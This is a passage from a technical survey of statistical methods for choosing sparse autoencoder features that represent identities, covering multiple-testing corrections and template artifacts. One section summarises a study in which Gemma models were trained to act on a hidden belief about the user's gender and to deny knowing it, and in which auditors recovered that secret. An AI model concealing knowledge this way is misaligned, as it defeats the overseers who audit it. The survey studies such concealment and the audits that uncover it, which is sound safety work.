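B scores higher than A on the difference of means, which is probably the most common score. B also scores higher on firing frequency, because A fires weakly on one "man" prompt. If the researcher counted only activations above 2 as firing, A would lead 9 to 3, so the firing-frequency ranking depends heavily on the threshold.

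Only the regression identifies C as a template artifact. C looks like a reasonable candidate on the other scores, and Cohen's $d$ even ranks it above B. The regression coefficient doesn't reveal B's dependence on one template, because the prompts for B are already balanced and its average difference is real. The standard error does reveal it. Dividing each coefficient by its standard error gives about 19 for A and 1.1 for B, because A's advantage is nearly the same in all four templates while almost all of B's comes from one.

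A variance decomposition shows this more directly. For two identities and four templates, the total variation splits into three sums:

$$\underbrace{\sum_{i,j}(a_{ij}-\bar a)^2}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{4\sum_i(\bar a_{i\cdot}-\bar a)^2}_{\text{identity}} + \underbrace{2\sum_j(\bar a_{\cdot j}-\bar a)^2}_{\text{template}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i,j}(a_{ij}-\bar a_{i\cdot}-\bar a_{\cdot j}+\bar a)^2}_{\text{interaction}}$$

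where $\bar a_{i\cdot}$ is the average for identity $i$, $\bar a_{\cdot j}$ is the average for template $j$, and $\bar a$ is the average of all eight cells. For A, the overall average is 3 and the averages for the identities are 5.75 and 0.25, each 2.75 away from it. The identity sum is therefore $4 \times (2.75^2 + 2.75^2) = 60.5$, out of a total of 62. For B, the identity averages are each 2.875 away from the overall average, so the identity sum is 66.1, but the total is 418.9.

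| Source of variation | A | B | C, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 60.5 (98%) | 66.1 (16%) | 0 (0%) |
| Template | 1.0 (2%) | 176.4 (42%) | 96 (100%) |
| Interaction | 0.5 (1%) | 176.4 (42%) | 0 (0%) |
| Total | 62.0 | 418.9 | 96 |

The interaction $\gamma_{ij}$ also includes ordinary noise when each cell has only one prompt, so a real study should use several prompts per cell, for example with different closing requests.

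A sensible ranking would use both the identity share and the size of the difference, since a feature with tiny activations can also have a high share. It also helps to compare the differences template by template. They are 6, 5, 5 and 6 for feature A (median 5.5), and 22, 0, 0 and 1 for feature B (median 0.5). These checks don't rule out that A merely detects the word "woman".

### Testing thousands of features at once

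A feature can also score highly by chance. Suppose an SAE has 65,536 features and none of them differs between the two identities. If a researcher tests each one and accepts any result that would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, about 655 features will pass ($65{,}536 \times 0.01$). Some of these will have labels about gender or family, so the top of the list may well look convincing.

The strictest common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Keeping the chance of any false positive below 5% would require a p-value below about 0.0000008 for each feature. This makes sense for a claim about one particular feature, but it is stricter than necessary for a shortlist that will be tested further.

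The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the features it keeps. The researcher sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, chooses a tolerable rate $q$, and finds the largest $k$ for which:

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

The researcher then keeps the first $k$ features. With 65,536 features and $q$ at 10%, a feature that passes alone needs a p-value of at most about 0.0000015, but if 200 features pass together, the weakest needs only about 0.0003. The guarantee holds when the tests are independent or positively related in a certain way. SAE features often fire together or exclude each other, so their tests may not meet this condition. A version valid under any dependence divides the thresholds by about 12 for an SAE of this size.

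#### Shuffling the identity labels

All these corrections need reliable p-values. Textbook formulas often assume roughly bell-shaped data, but SAE activations are mostly zeros with a few large values. Computing p-values by shuffling the identity labels avoids that assumption.

The researcher computes a feature's score, randomly reassigns "woman" and "man" among the prompts of each template, and computes the score again. After many shuffles, the p-value is roughly the share of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels. The researcher shuffles within each template to preserve any imbalance. In the unbalanced example, C scores 4 in every shuffle because its activations don't vary within a template, so its real score of 4 is not significant. If the researcher shuffled across templates, C would usually score close to zero, and its real score would wrongly appear significant.

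The researcher can use the same shuffles to correct for multiple testing. For each shuffle, they record the highest score that any feature achieves, and they accept only features whose real scores beat 95% of these maxima. Each shuffle moves whole prompts, so it preserves the features' usual tendency to fire together. This works best when the scores share a common scale, because otherwise a few features with huge activations will set the threshold.

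But within-template shuffling doesn't rule out B. With 50 prompts per identity in template 1, B would fire on every prompt about women and none about men, and no shuffle is likely to match that difference. B does respond to identity, but only in that template. To test whether a difference extends to other templates, the researcher has to treat each template as a single observation and flip the two labels for the whole template at once. Four templates allow only 16 combinations, so even A's p-value can't be below 1/16, and B's is 1/4.

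By this rough calculation, twenty templates are enough for a single feature among 65,536 to pass the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at a 10% false discovery rate, because they allow about a million combinations. Thirteen are enough if at least 100 features favour "woman" in every template. A researcher with fewer templates can first discard features that rarely fire, as long as the rule for discarding them doesn't use the identity labels.

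#### What a statistical filter can miss

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses a different correction, knockoffs, which gives every feature a synthetic twin. The twin has the same correlations with the other features but adds no information about the label. A regression then predicts the label from the features and twins together. If a feature gets a much larger coefficient than its twin, it probably carries information about the label. The number of twins with much larger coefficients than their features provides an estimate of how many features would exceed their twins by chance.

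Enkhbayar tried knockoffs on 4,096 sentences from movie reviews, using an SAE for Pythia-70M, a very small model. The method can't handle more features than examples, so Enkhbayar started with the 512 of 32,768 features that had the highest average activations. Knockoffs selected 129 of them at a target false discovery rate of 10%.

The paper goes too far in concluding that about a quarter of the 512 features carry sentiment and the rest are noise or spurious correlation. A feature can fail because the test is weak or because another feature already contains the same information. The guarantee also depends on treating the activations as bell-shaped. The preselection favours features that fire often, which is a drawback for identity concepts because a feature for a small religious group may rarely fire. The test measures association with the label, so a template detector could pass if positive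 and negative reviews used different templates.

Mencattini, Cadei and Locatello (2025), in *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce*, prove that with enough data, even a Bonferroni correction flags every feature with a nonzero difference, however small. The test statistic grows with the square root of the sample size, while the threshold depends only on the number of features. For example, a feature whose averages differ by a tenth of a standard deviation typically reaches the Bonferroni threshold for 65,536 features at about 5,000 prompts per identity. SAE features rarely separate concepts perfectly, so testing on a very large set of prompts can return thousands of "significant" identity features.

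One way to choose features is to select the strongest one, control for it, and test the others again, repeating until no new feature is significant. This method has been tested on images and an ecology experiment with ants, so its value for language models is an open question. A simpler precaution is to require a minimum difference as well as a low p-value.

### Adding prompts until the answer is clear

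Researchers rarely fix the number of prompts in advance. They try 50, see a promising result, and write 50 more. Ordinary p-values aren't valid under this procedure, because each extra check is another chance of a false positive. With anytime-valid tests, researchers can check after every prompt and stop whenever the evidence is strong enough.

These tests use e-values. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) describes an e-value as a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if there is no effect. A test that declares an effect when the e-value reaches $1/\alpha$ has a false-positive rate of at most $\alpha$, so a threshold of 20 keeps the rate at or below 5%. The product of e-values from independent observations is also an e-value, so the tests can accumulate evidence by multiplying them.

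This works like a series of bets. Suppose a researcher starts with a capital of 1 and runs pairs of prompts that differ only in using "woman" or "man". For each pair, the researcher bets 80% of the current capital that the "woman" prompt will activate the feature more. A win multiplies the capital by 1.8, a loss multiplies it by 0.2, and a tie leaves it unchanged. If identity makes no difference, wins and losses are equally likely and the capital doesn't grow on average. Six straight wins raise it to about 34, enough to declare an effect at the 5% level.

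When testing many features, the researcher can use e-BH, a version of Benjamini-Hochberg for e-values. It keeps the largest group of $k$ features whose e-values are all at least $m/(k\alpha)$. For 100 of 65,536 features to pass at 5%, each needs an e-value of about 13,100, or 17 straight wins. Unlike the basic version of Benjamini-Hochberg, e-BH is valid however the features depend on each other. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives this as one of the main reasons to use e-values. Each pair should use a new template, since B could otherwise win indefinitely on template 1.

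Khera (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, applies this approach to SAE features, but to test a different question: whether removing a feature changes the model's output. In a synthetic task with a known answer, the procedure made no false discoveries in 10 runs. On GPT-2 small, Khera tested 89 candidate features on a task in which the model must identify which of two people in a sentence is the indirect object. The procedure kept six, five of which have published interpretations that fit the task. Knockoffs, assuming a bell-shaped distribution as Enkhbayar does, kept none.

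This is encouraging, but it covers a single task on an old model, and a feature that the output depends on may still be a template artifact. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) applies similar methods to intervention experiments more generally, producing confidence intervals that stay valid while the experiment runs. Neither study ranks features for identities, but the mathematics carries over easily and would suit a search in which every new template takes effort to write.

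### Choosing by a single prompt or by a label

In many searches, the researcher enters one relevant prompt and looks at the features that activate most strongly, without computing a contrast score. *Qwen-Scope* describes a case where this worked well. A Qwen3 model had answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The researchers ranked the features by their activation on that answer, found one for Chinese text, and removed the Chinese by suppressing it. They could check the result immediately because Chinese text is easy to recognise, but there is no such simple check for an identity.

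In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used single prompts to search for features in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from that year. For the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", one of the top five features represents that bridge. The other four respond respectively to the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", "Bridge" in the names of other bridges, and the names of landmarks. An identity word would probably produce a similar mixture.

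The most active features aren't necessarily the most influential. When Templeton and colleagues asked a model for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal affected the answer most. They also warn that the top features often reflect syntax, punctuation or specific words. To filter these out, they kept features that were active on every prompt in a set and inactive on "negative" prompts, which amounts to a crude contrast score.

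"Scaling Monosemanticity" looked for features related to the model's self by asking Claude what it is like to be Claude, what is going on in its head, how it is doing and how it feels. It ranked features by their activation across these questions and removed any that also fired on "What is the weather today?" in the same format. The top twelve features included ghosts and souls, robots, an AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity, entrapment, and fictional characters who realise they are fictional.

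A single question about the weather is a weak control. It removes features for the dialogue format, but the other questions all address "you" and are about an inner state or well-being, so a feature for small talk can still pass. The first feature on the list seems to be one, since its description is about people who say "I'm fine" without meaning it. Another feature on the list responds to quotation marks and reported speech. Asking a human character the same four questions would be a better control, because features for small talk would fire there too.

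Templeton and colleagues caution against reading too much into the list. They note that features about dangerous AI or consciousness don't imply that the model has malicious goals or is conscious. The model might use an emotion feature while telling the user that it has no emotions. They have better evidence about the role of another feature, which fires on dialogue and assistants. When they set it to a strongly negative value, Claude answered "Who are you?" by claiming to be a person. This suggests that the feature plays a role in the assistant persona, although it is only one example.

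Simbeck and Mahran (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability with SAEs*, combined many single-prompt searches in a larger study of religion. They took 13 terms for each of five religions, such as "mosque" and "Quran" for Islam, and 12 terms about violence, such as "terrorist" and "bomb", and put them in sentences like "This is a mosque". For each sentence they stored the 20 most active features from Neuronpedia, then counted how many each religion shared with the violence terms. They divided each religion's count by the average for the five religions and multiplied by 100.

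Islam had the highest index in all five models, between 109 and 122. In Gemma-2-2B, it shared 45 features with the violence terms, while the other religions shared 36 or 37. Consistency across models is some evidence of a real association, but three of the five are Gemma models, and in Llama-3.1-8B Islam shared only 12 features, compared with 10 or 11 for the other religions. The paper reports no significance test. Shuffling the terms among the religions would have provided one and shown whether a few terms account for the difference.

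The common frame can also inflate every overlap, because religion and violence terms share it and features for "This is a" can appear in both lists. Simbeck and Mahran chose the frame so that its effect would be equal for every religion, which is reasonable for comparing religions with each other. In Gemma-2-9B, however, all four religions other than Islam share exactly 17 features with the violence terms. If most of those reflect the frame, the index is a poor measure of the strength of the association. The paper also reports 18 unique features for all the religious prompts combined in this model, but 22 shared between Islam alone and violence, so one of the counts must be something other than what the paper describes.

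In a second analysis, Simbeck and Mahran searched the example texts of the selected features for words related to crime. Islam had the highest share in the three Gemma models, but Hinduism had the highest in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. The study supports further investigation of Islam and violence in the Gemma models, but it doesn't identify a feature that researchers could confidently call "Islam".

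Labels offer another shortcut, because a language model can read hundreds of them and pick out those about gender. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, tested whether such descriptions help an auditor. They trained versions of Gemma-2-9B to answer as if the user were a woman, or as if the user were a man, and to deny knowing the user's gender. They ranked SAE features with this score:

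$$\text{score}(f) = \bar a_f \cdot \log\frac{1}{d_f}$$

where $\bar a_f$ is the feature's average activation at selected tokens and $d_f$ is its density. A feature with an average of 2 and a density of 1% scores 9.2, while one with an average of 5 and a density of 50% scores 3.5. This removes features that fire everywhere, but it compares a prompt with general text instead of another identity. A rare sentence frame therefore benefits as much as a rare concept does. For feature 22429, the possible "as a" detector in GPT-2, the density term would multiply the activation by 6.4.

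A smaller model, Gemma-3-4B, then used the descriptions to guess the user's gender. A set could contain 200 descriptions, enough to hurt the small model's performance, so the researchers split the task into stages. The descriptions generally helped, but descriptions of features from the original model, before the secret training, did not. This control suggests that the information came from the secret training and not from the wording of the prompts. Lists of related tokens worked better than descriptions, whose usefulness depended heavily on their quality. Starting the secretly trained model's answer with part of a sentence that would reveal the secret, and having the model complete it, succeeded more than 90% of the time.

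Feature labels can give an auditor a useful hint about gender even if several of them are wrong, but choosing a feature to study or remove requires each individual label to be right. A search by label can miss a relevant feature, such as the heart-valve feature labelled as vehicle maintenance, or accept a doubtful one, such as feature 22429, labelled "gender and occupation".

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a more careful workflow for Gemma-2-2B. A language model judges whether a feature fits the topic under study, but the workflow also proposes an explanation, tests it against the feature's activations and revises it. It can delete features that don't match the topic, although this option is off by default. Leaving it off seems wise for identity work. A researcher can instead rank the features by a contrast score, then read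 the labels and check the example texts of any high-scoring feature whose label is surprising.

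## Why template artifacts rank highly

A contrast score is high for features that reliably separate two sets of prompts, and in template prompts the most reliable difference is often a word or phrase. Even before ranking, the SAE is biased toward features for repeated patterns, because it can represent a pattern that looks the same every time with a few active features.

### What the sparsity penalty keeps

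Ma and colleagues describe this bias with a simple mathematical model, which they developed for reasoning features. They split an activation into a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and everything that varies between different ways of writing out the same reasoning:

$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_1$ is the direction of the cue and $a$ is its strength. The random vector $\mathbf{g}$ lies in the span of $k-1$ other directions, all orthogonal to $\mathbf{v}_1$ and to each other. Its coordinate along each of these directions is normally distributed with mean zero and variance $1/(k-1)$, so the expected squared length of $b\,\mathbf{g}$ is $b^2$ for any $k$. For identity, the cue could be the word "Muslim" or the phrase "As a", and $\mathbf{g}$ could represent the many ways a text can be about a Muslim.

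The SAE in this model has one feature for each of the $k$ directions, so without a penalty it would reproduce $\mathbf{h}$ perfectly. With the penalty, it chooses the feature values $\mathbf{z}$ that minimise:

$$\|\mathbf{h} - W\mathbf{z}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

where the columns of $W$ are the $k$ directions. Because these are at right angles, each feature has its own separate problem with a simple solution: move the coordinate towards zero by $\lambda/2$, and set it to zero if it is smaller than that. The cue is one large coordinate, so it keeps a value of $a - \lambda/2$. The rest consists of many small coordinates, most of which can fall below the threshold and disappear.

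Theorem 3.1 in the paper limits how much of the varied part survives on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=2}^{k} z_i^2\Big] \le b^2\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

The left side is the recovered energy, the squared length of what the SAE keeps. The quantity $u$ is the threshold in standard deviations of one coordinate. It grows with the number of directions because the same total variation is spread over more coordinates, so each has a smaller standard deviation.

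Suppose $\lambda/b = 0.5$. With 16 directions, $u = 0.5 \times 4/2 = 1$, and the bound is $0.798 \times 0.607 \approx 48\%$ of the original energy. With 144 directions, $u = 0.5 \times 12/2 = 3$, and the bound is $0.798 \times 0.0111/3 \approx 0.3\%$.

| | 16 directions | 144 directions |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates above the threshold | 32% | 0.27% |
| Bound on recovered energy | 48% | 0.3% |
| Exact recovered energy | 15% | 0.04% |
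| Energy kept by a cue with $a = b$ | 56% | 56% |

A formula in the proof gives the exact values: $2[(1+u^2)(1-\Phi(u)) - u\,\phi(u)]$, where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The real loss is greater than the bound implies. A cue that starts with the same energy keeps 56% of it in both cases.

A Top-K SAE has no penalty to shrink the cue, so it keeps the cue whole as long as it is among the $K$ largest activations. For the varied part, Ma and colleagues prove that the expected share is at most:

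$$\frac{K}{k-1}\big(2\ln(2(k-1)) + 2\big)$$

With $K = 50$ and 4,000 directions, this limit is 25%. With 144 directions it exceeds 100%, so it has no effect. The bias can still occur in a Top-K SAE, but the theorem guarantees it only when the variation is spread over far more directions than the SAE has active features.

### From the penalty to the ranking

The sparsity penalty determines which features the SAE learns, and researchers then use a contrast score to choose which of those to examine. Suppose the comparison prompts contain neither the template's cue nor the part that varies between identity prompts. The cue's feature fires at the same strength on every identity prompt and never on the others, so its AUC is 1, and Cohen's $d$ is infinite because the activations have no spread within either group.

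Activations in an ordinary SAE can't be negative, so each of the other features would fire on about 16% of the identity prompts with 16 directions and on 0.13% with 144, giving AUCs of about 0.58 and 0.501. Ma and colleagues don't make this calculation, but it follows from their model if activations can't be negative. The features that carry the varied content would rank low, and a rule that discards rarely active features would probably remove them.

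### How far the theorem reaches

Ma and colleagues say the model is intentionally simplified and serves as motivation. It assumes a perfect set of directions and a perfect choice of feature values, while a real SAE has to learn both. They say their results don't rule out features that mix a cue with some reasoning, or reasoning that is spread over many features or represented nonlinearly. They also don't treat wording and reasoning as opposites, since reasoning in text always involves some wording. Their experiments, which also concern reasoning, fit the theory but don't prove that sparsity is the cause.

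Applying the theorem to identity is an inference. It depends especially on the assumption that the varied part averages to zero, so that different ways of expressing the same reasoning share no direction except the cue. If a model represents every text about a Muslim partly with one shared direction, that direction is also stable, and the SAE will keep it as easily as it keeps the word.

Some identities may have a shared direction of this kind. Gender is a plausible candidate because it affects pronouns in many sentences. A persona with many small habits of speech seems closer to the spread-out case. The theorem doesn't show which case applies to a particular identity, but it explains why a high rank is poor evidence that a feature represents meaning.

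### Other pressures from training

SAE training has another bias towards surface detail. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) points out that standard training reconstructs the activation at each token separately and weights every position equally. Representing surface details as well as meaning therefore reduces reconstruction error. This applies to Top-K SAEs too.

An L1 penalty can even create a false contrast. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compares the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B using crosscoders, a variant of SAEs that learns one set of features for two models and gives each feature a separate direction in each model. A feature whose direction has zero length in the base model looks unique to the chat model.

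But the L1 penalty can shrink a small direction to zero even when the base model uses the concept. Other features can also represent the same concept in the base model. The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 "chat-only" features, most of which failed tests for these two problems. A crosscoder that kept only the largest activations largely avoided both problems. They matter when looking for the assistant's identity by comparing a model before and after chat training.

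### Artifacts sorted by trigger

Different artifacts need different test prompts. The table assumes a candidate feature for "Muslim" except where it names another.

| Trigger | Prompt that would expose it | Sign of an artifact |
|---|---|---|
| The identity word | "The word 'Muslim' has six letters." | The feature fires, although the sentence describes nobody |
| The frame | "As a left-handed person, I think rents are too high." | The feature fires, although the sentence mentions no religion |
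| Grammar or token count | "You are an old woman." (candidate for "Asian", selected against "Hispanic") | The feature fires on "an" |
| Token position or turn marker | "It rained all morning. As a Muslim, I think rents are too high." | The feature goes silent, or fires on "It" |
| Content that travels with the identity | "Youssef sings in the choir of his Coptic church." (candidate selected using names) | The feature fires, although Youssef is a Christian |

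A candidate feature may rank highly because it detects the identity word itself. Such word detectors are common, at least in old models. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that 76% of features in layer 8 of GPT-2 small responded to at least one individual token, and that the most common tokens get their own features while less common tokens with similar meanings share one. If identity words follow the same pattern, "woman" would have its own feature, but "Sikh" and "Jain" might share one. A candidate for a small religious group should therefore also be tested on prompts about similar groups.

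A frame can trigger a feature through the task it sets as well as through its words. Danilov and colleagues describe two features at layer 9 of Gemma-3-4B-IT, 133 and 4360, that are active in roleplay and stories but rarely in ordinary assistant replies. When the user asked for a story, both fired in 100% of samples. When the model continued a story opening without being asked for a story, feature 133 still fired in 100% of samples, but feature 4360 fired in only 20.5%. So feature 4360 depends largely on the request, while feature 133 accompanies the characters' speech. This difference would not show up in a dataset that contained only requests for stories.

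Changing the identity term can also change a prompt's grammar and token count. A switch from "a" to "an" remains even when every identity appears in every frame, because the article changes with the identity. It helps to use a control that shares the side effect. "Left-handed person" is a better match for "nonbinary person" than "man" is, because it is also a long phrase that ends in "person".

**Token position.** *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature that fires at the start of sentences, on words as different as "Every", "Serum" and "Buy". The tokens it fires on are about as varied as 80 equally common ones (an entropy of 6.32 bits), but their positions hardly vary. This combination is a useful warning sign, because in a template that begins with the identity, such as "Muslims are", a feature like this fires on the identity word every time.

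A feature may rank highly because it responds to content that accompanies the identity concept. This trigger is the hardest to remove because the content is real information that survives rewording. The name Youssef, for example, suggests both a religion and a region. The surname Worthington may suggest money as well as whiteness, and a sentence about a poor White family with a different surname would help test this. The hospital feature that fired on both "African American" and cocaine use is another example, though whether it counts as an artifact depends on what the researcher claims it represents.

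In a study with balanced prompts and matched controls, features that detect specific words or content accompanying the identity are probably the main artifacts that still rank highly, because their activations change with the identity.

### When the template helps to produce the identity

A researcher can replace the frame around an identity such as "Muslim" without changing the identity, but the chat template is harder to separate from the assistant's identity. According to *The Assistant Axis*, the Assistant persona is a product of the training that follows next-word prediction. Chat models normally see their chat template during that training, so the persona and the template's markers develop together.

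Minder and colleagues found that 40% of their chat-only features fire mainly on the template's tokens. They then ran a hybrid of the base and chat models, using the chat model's activations at template tokens and the base model's everywhere else. They had previously added the more chat-specific half of their selected features to the base model's activations, which closed about half of the gap between the two models' predictions for the opening tokens of a reply. The hybrid's predictions came at least as close to the chat model's as those from adding the features. This result comes from one layer of one small model, but it suggests that discarding every feature that fires on template tokens would throw away much of what distinguishes the chat model from the base model.

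*As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) tested how the chat template affects what a model writes about itself. It compared eight base models with their instruct versions, which are trained further to follow instructions. The models came from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families and had between 1 and 9 billion parameters. The base models were given plain text, and the instruct models were tested both with and without their chat template.

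There were ten prompts in each of four categories, such as questions about the model itself and factual questions. Each model answered every prompt ten times in each condition, which gives 9,600 answers. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether an answer contained a disclaimer ("I'm just a language model") or an experiential claim ("I feel"), and rated self-reference from 0 to 2. On 87 answers that Maczan also labelled by hand, the two agreed perfectly about disclaimers. These are the averages for the prompts that invite self-reference:

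| Condition | Disclaimers | Experiential claims | Self-reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain text | 12% | 5.5% | 0.72 |
| Instruct model, plain text | 36% | 15% | 1.27 |
| Instruct model, chat template | 53% | 1% | 1.90 |

In all eight instruct models, the template raised disclaimers and lowered experiential claims. Maczan's description of the template as a switch fits the experiential claims, which almost vanish, but overstates the effect on disclaimers. Disclaimers rise by 24 percentage points from base to instruct model and by another 17 with the template, so the weights matter at least as much as the template. The study didn't test base models with the template, so it can't show what the template markers do without instruct training.

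Maczan then looked for the effect inside three of the models. The disclaimer direction was the average activation when the model disclaimed minus the average when it didn't, so these are not SAE features. Adding the direction to a model without its template roughly reproduced the template's effect:

| Model | No template | No template, direction added | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28% | 50% | 40% |
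| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 53% | 52% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52% | 75% | 75% |

With the template on, adding the direction raised disclaimers by 21 points on average, and subtracting it lowered them by about 16. A random direction of the same size had little effect in Llama and Gemma, but it lowered disclaimers by 25 points in Qwen, which Maczan can't explain. Maczan also derived the direction from the same set of prompts used to test it, so it is unclear how well the direction works on other prompts.

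Disclaimers and experiential claims don't seem to be opposite ends of one scale. Their directions had cosine similarities of 0.17 to 0.44, where exact opposites would have −1, and suppressing disclaimers mostly left experiential claims unchanged. Another explanation is that removing the template changes who is speaking. Gemma without a template wrote of "a ceaseless river of data flowing through me" when asked what it feels like to be itself. Those could easily be the words of a character in a story, since a model given plain text may continue it as fiction.

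### What "artifact" can mean for the assistant

To test whether a feature is a template artifact, researchers can change either the identity or the template while holding the other fixed, and check whether the feature changes with the identity. This is more useful than counting every feature that depends on the template as an artifact, because that definition would include much of the assistant's identity.

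*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a good design for this. It puts the same text in an Assistant, User or System message, so only the role marking differs. In 13 of 25 open-weight models, the internal representations separated the Assistant version from the other two. Comparing User with System is a valuable control, because a feature that responds to any change of marker would separate those two as well.

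Seven of the 13 models could also identify their own messages. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for its own messages and at most 0.07 for the others. In six models, one of them tested both with and without written reasoning, the researchers replaced the values of the model's own message along eight directions per layer with those of the same text as a User message. The rate of "you" fell to 0.07 or less every time, while answers to arithmetic questions and questions about the message's content stayed at least 93% correct.

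The edit also changed the model's behaviour in a guessing game where it had to infer its role from who had written a message, without being asked who the writer was. The models use this difference to tell their own messages from other people's, so it would be odd to call it an artifact, even though it comes entirely from the template. These are fitted directions, so whether a single SAE feature can have the same effect is an open question.

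A role is still not the same thing as a character. When Gemma plays Poppy the dog, the template marks the reply as the model's turn, but the speaker is no longer the default assistant. Three prompts can separate the possibilities:

| What the feature tracks | Assistant's reply | Same text as a User message | Reply as Poppy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn markers in general | fires | fires | fires |
| The model's role | fires | silent | fires |
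| The default Assistant character | fires | silent | silent |

In a study of the assistant's identity, only the top row is a template artifact. The middle row would also be one if the researcher claimed to have found the Assistant's character.

Real features can fail to match any single row of the table. At layer 22, Danilov and colleagues found a feature for Gemma's identity as a language model made by Google. It fired in 11% to 67.7% of samples for the four personas, but in no more than 2.2% of story samples. All of these prompts use the same chat template, so the template alone can't explain the difference, although the wording of the requests might.

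Repeating a test across model families adds evidence, because each family marks the same roles with different tokens. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) argues that an effect that appears across families can't be an artifact of any single template. The effect could still be a response to turn markers in general, so each family still needs the User-message comparison.

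## Screening out low-signal features and template artifacts

A ranked list of candidates usually includes features that fire too rarely or too evenly to mean much, and others that respond to the template. Fixed rules can remove many of both before a researcher tests features individually. The most detailed rules for identity work come from Danilov and colleagues, who searched Gemma-3-4B-IT for features that represent who is speaking. Some of their rules have odd consequences, which readers can work out from the numbers in the paper.

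### A hundredfold cut in four steps

The study started with 100 everyday user messages and rewrote each in 75 ways, combining 25 emotions with three targets (the model, the user or someone else). The default Assistant and four personas each answered all 7,500 messages. The personas were Jamy, a janitor at a CD store; Jane, an English teacher; a factory robot; and Poppy, a dog. Messages aimed at the model included details to suit the persona, but the others differed from one persona to the next only in the opening "You are" line. Another 5,000 prompts asked for a story in which a character expresses one of the emotions. The total is 42,500 samples in six categories.

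Thousands of features fired at least once at the tokens between turns or at the pronouns "you" and "I". Four filters followed:

1. **Frequency.** A feature must be active in at least 40% of samples at a boundary token, or 60% at a pronoun.
2. **Evenness.** Its density must differ enough between the six categories. The measure is an entropy, and features above 0.95 are dropped.
3. **Rephrasing.** It must stay active in at least 40% of samples when "You are" becomes "You're" or "Respond as", or when the story request becomes "Tell a story". In a harder version, the model continues a story opening without any request.
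4. **Steering.** Amplifying or suppressing it must change the model's writing consistently. Each feature gets 72 generated texts in six groups of 12, and a judge model must find the effect in at least 10 of the 12 texts in at least two groups.

| Layer | Features that fired | Features left |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 11,755 | 108 |
| 17 | 31,357 | 225 |
| 22 | 26,364 | 196 |

The steering filter probably removed few of the candidates. Danilov and colleagues ran 50 random directions per layer through it, and 36, 30 and 20 passed in the three layers. If real features pass at least as often as random directions, at most about 150, 375 and 490 features reached this filter, which means the first three filters removed at least 98% of the candidates in every layer.

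The random directions are more useful as a check on what the surviving features do. None of them made the model behave more like the Assistant, while 8, 5 and 2 of the surviving features did at the three layers. If random directions had this effect at the same rates, only three or four of the 86 that passed would have shown it, and the probability of finding none would be about 3%. Most of this evidence comes from layer 9, with little from the two deeper layers.

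### Forty per cent of which samples?

The frequency rule refers to 40% of "the dataset samples", which sounds like 40% of all 42,500. That can't be right. Feature 17452 at layer 9 fires on every story sample and on nothing else, and stories are only 11.8% of the data. The densities that the study reports for each category allow the same calculation for other survivors:

| Feature | Effect when amplified | Highest density in one category | Share of all samples |
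|---|---|---|---|
| 17452 (layer 9) | Describes how to write the story instead of writing it | 100% (Story) | 11.8% |
| 1697 (layer 9) | Overeager assistant | 82.5% (Assistant) | 21.4% |
| 25147 (layer 9) | Enthusiastic commentary about itself | 62.2% (Jamy) | 33.3% |
| 794 (layer 22) | Identity as Gemma, made by Google | 86.2% (Assistant) | 38.0% |
| 143 (layer 17) | Comforts and validates the user | 100% (Jane) | 88.0% |

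Only four of the 15 surviving Assistant-inducing features fire in at least 40% of all samples, but all 15 reach that threshold in at least one category. Treating the personas as a single roleplay category doesn't explain the results either, because feature 25147 fires in only 36% of roleplay samples. The rule applied was therefore probably that a feature had to fire in at least 40% of the samples in any one category. This matters for replication, because the rule as written would have removed most of the features the paper is about.

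The 40% floor comes from feature splitting, in which an SAE represents one concept with several narrower features. If a concept is always present and 2.5 features share it evenly, each fires in 1/2.5 = 40% of samples. Nobody has measured splitting in this SAE, so Danilov and colleagues call 2.5 a heuristic. Measurements on other SAEs average between about 1.5 and 3 features per concept, which would put the floor between 33% and 67%.

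The pronoun floor is higher because a sample can contain several pronouns, and a feature counts as active if it fires on any of them. If a sample has two pronouns and the feature has a 40% chance of firing on each, it fires in $1 - 0.6^2 = 64\%$ of samples, which the study rounds down to 60%. This calculation assumes the two firings are independent, but a feature that fires on one "you" in a message probably fires on the next, so the equivalent floor is between 40% and 64%.

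### What counts as uneven

For the second filter, let $d_c$ be a feature's density in category $c$, and $p_c$ its share of the six densities added together. The normalised entropy is:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln 6}\sum_{c=1}^{6} p_c \ln p_c, \qquad p_c = \frac{d_c}{\sum_k d_k}$$

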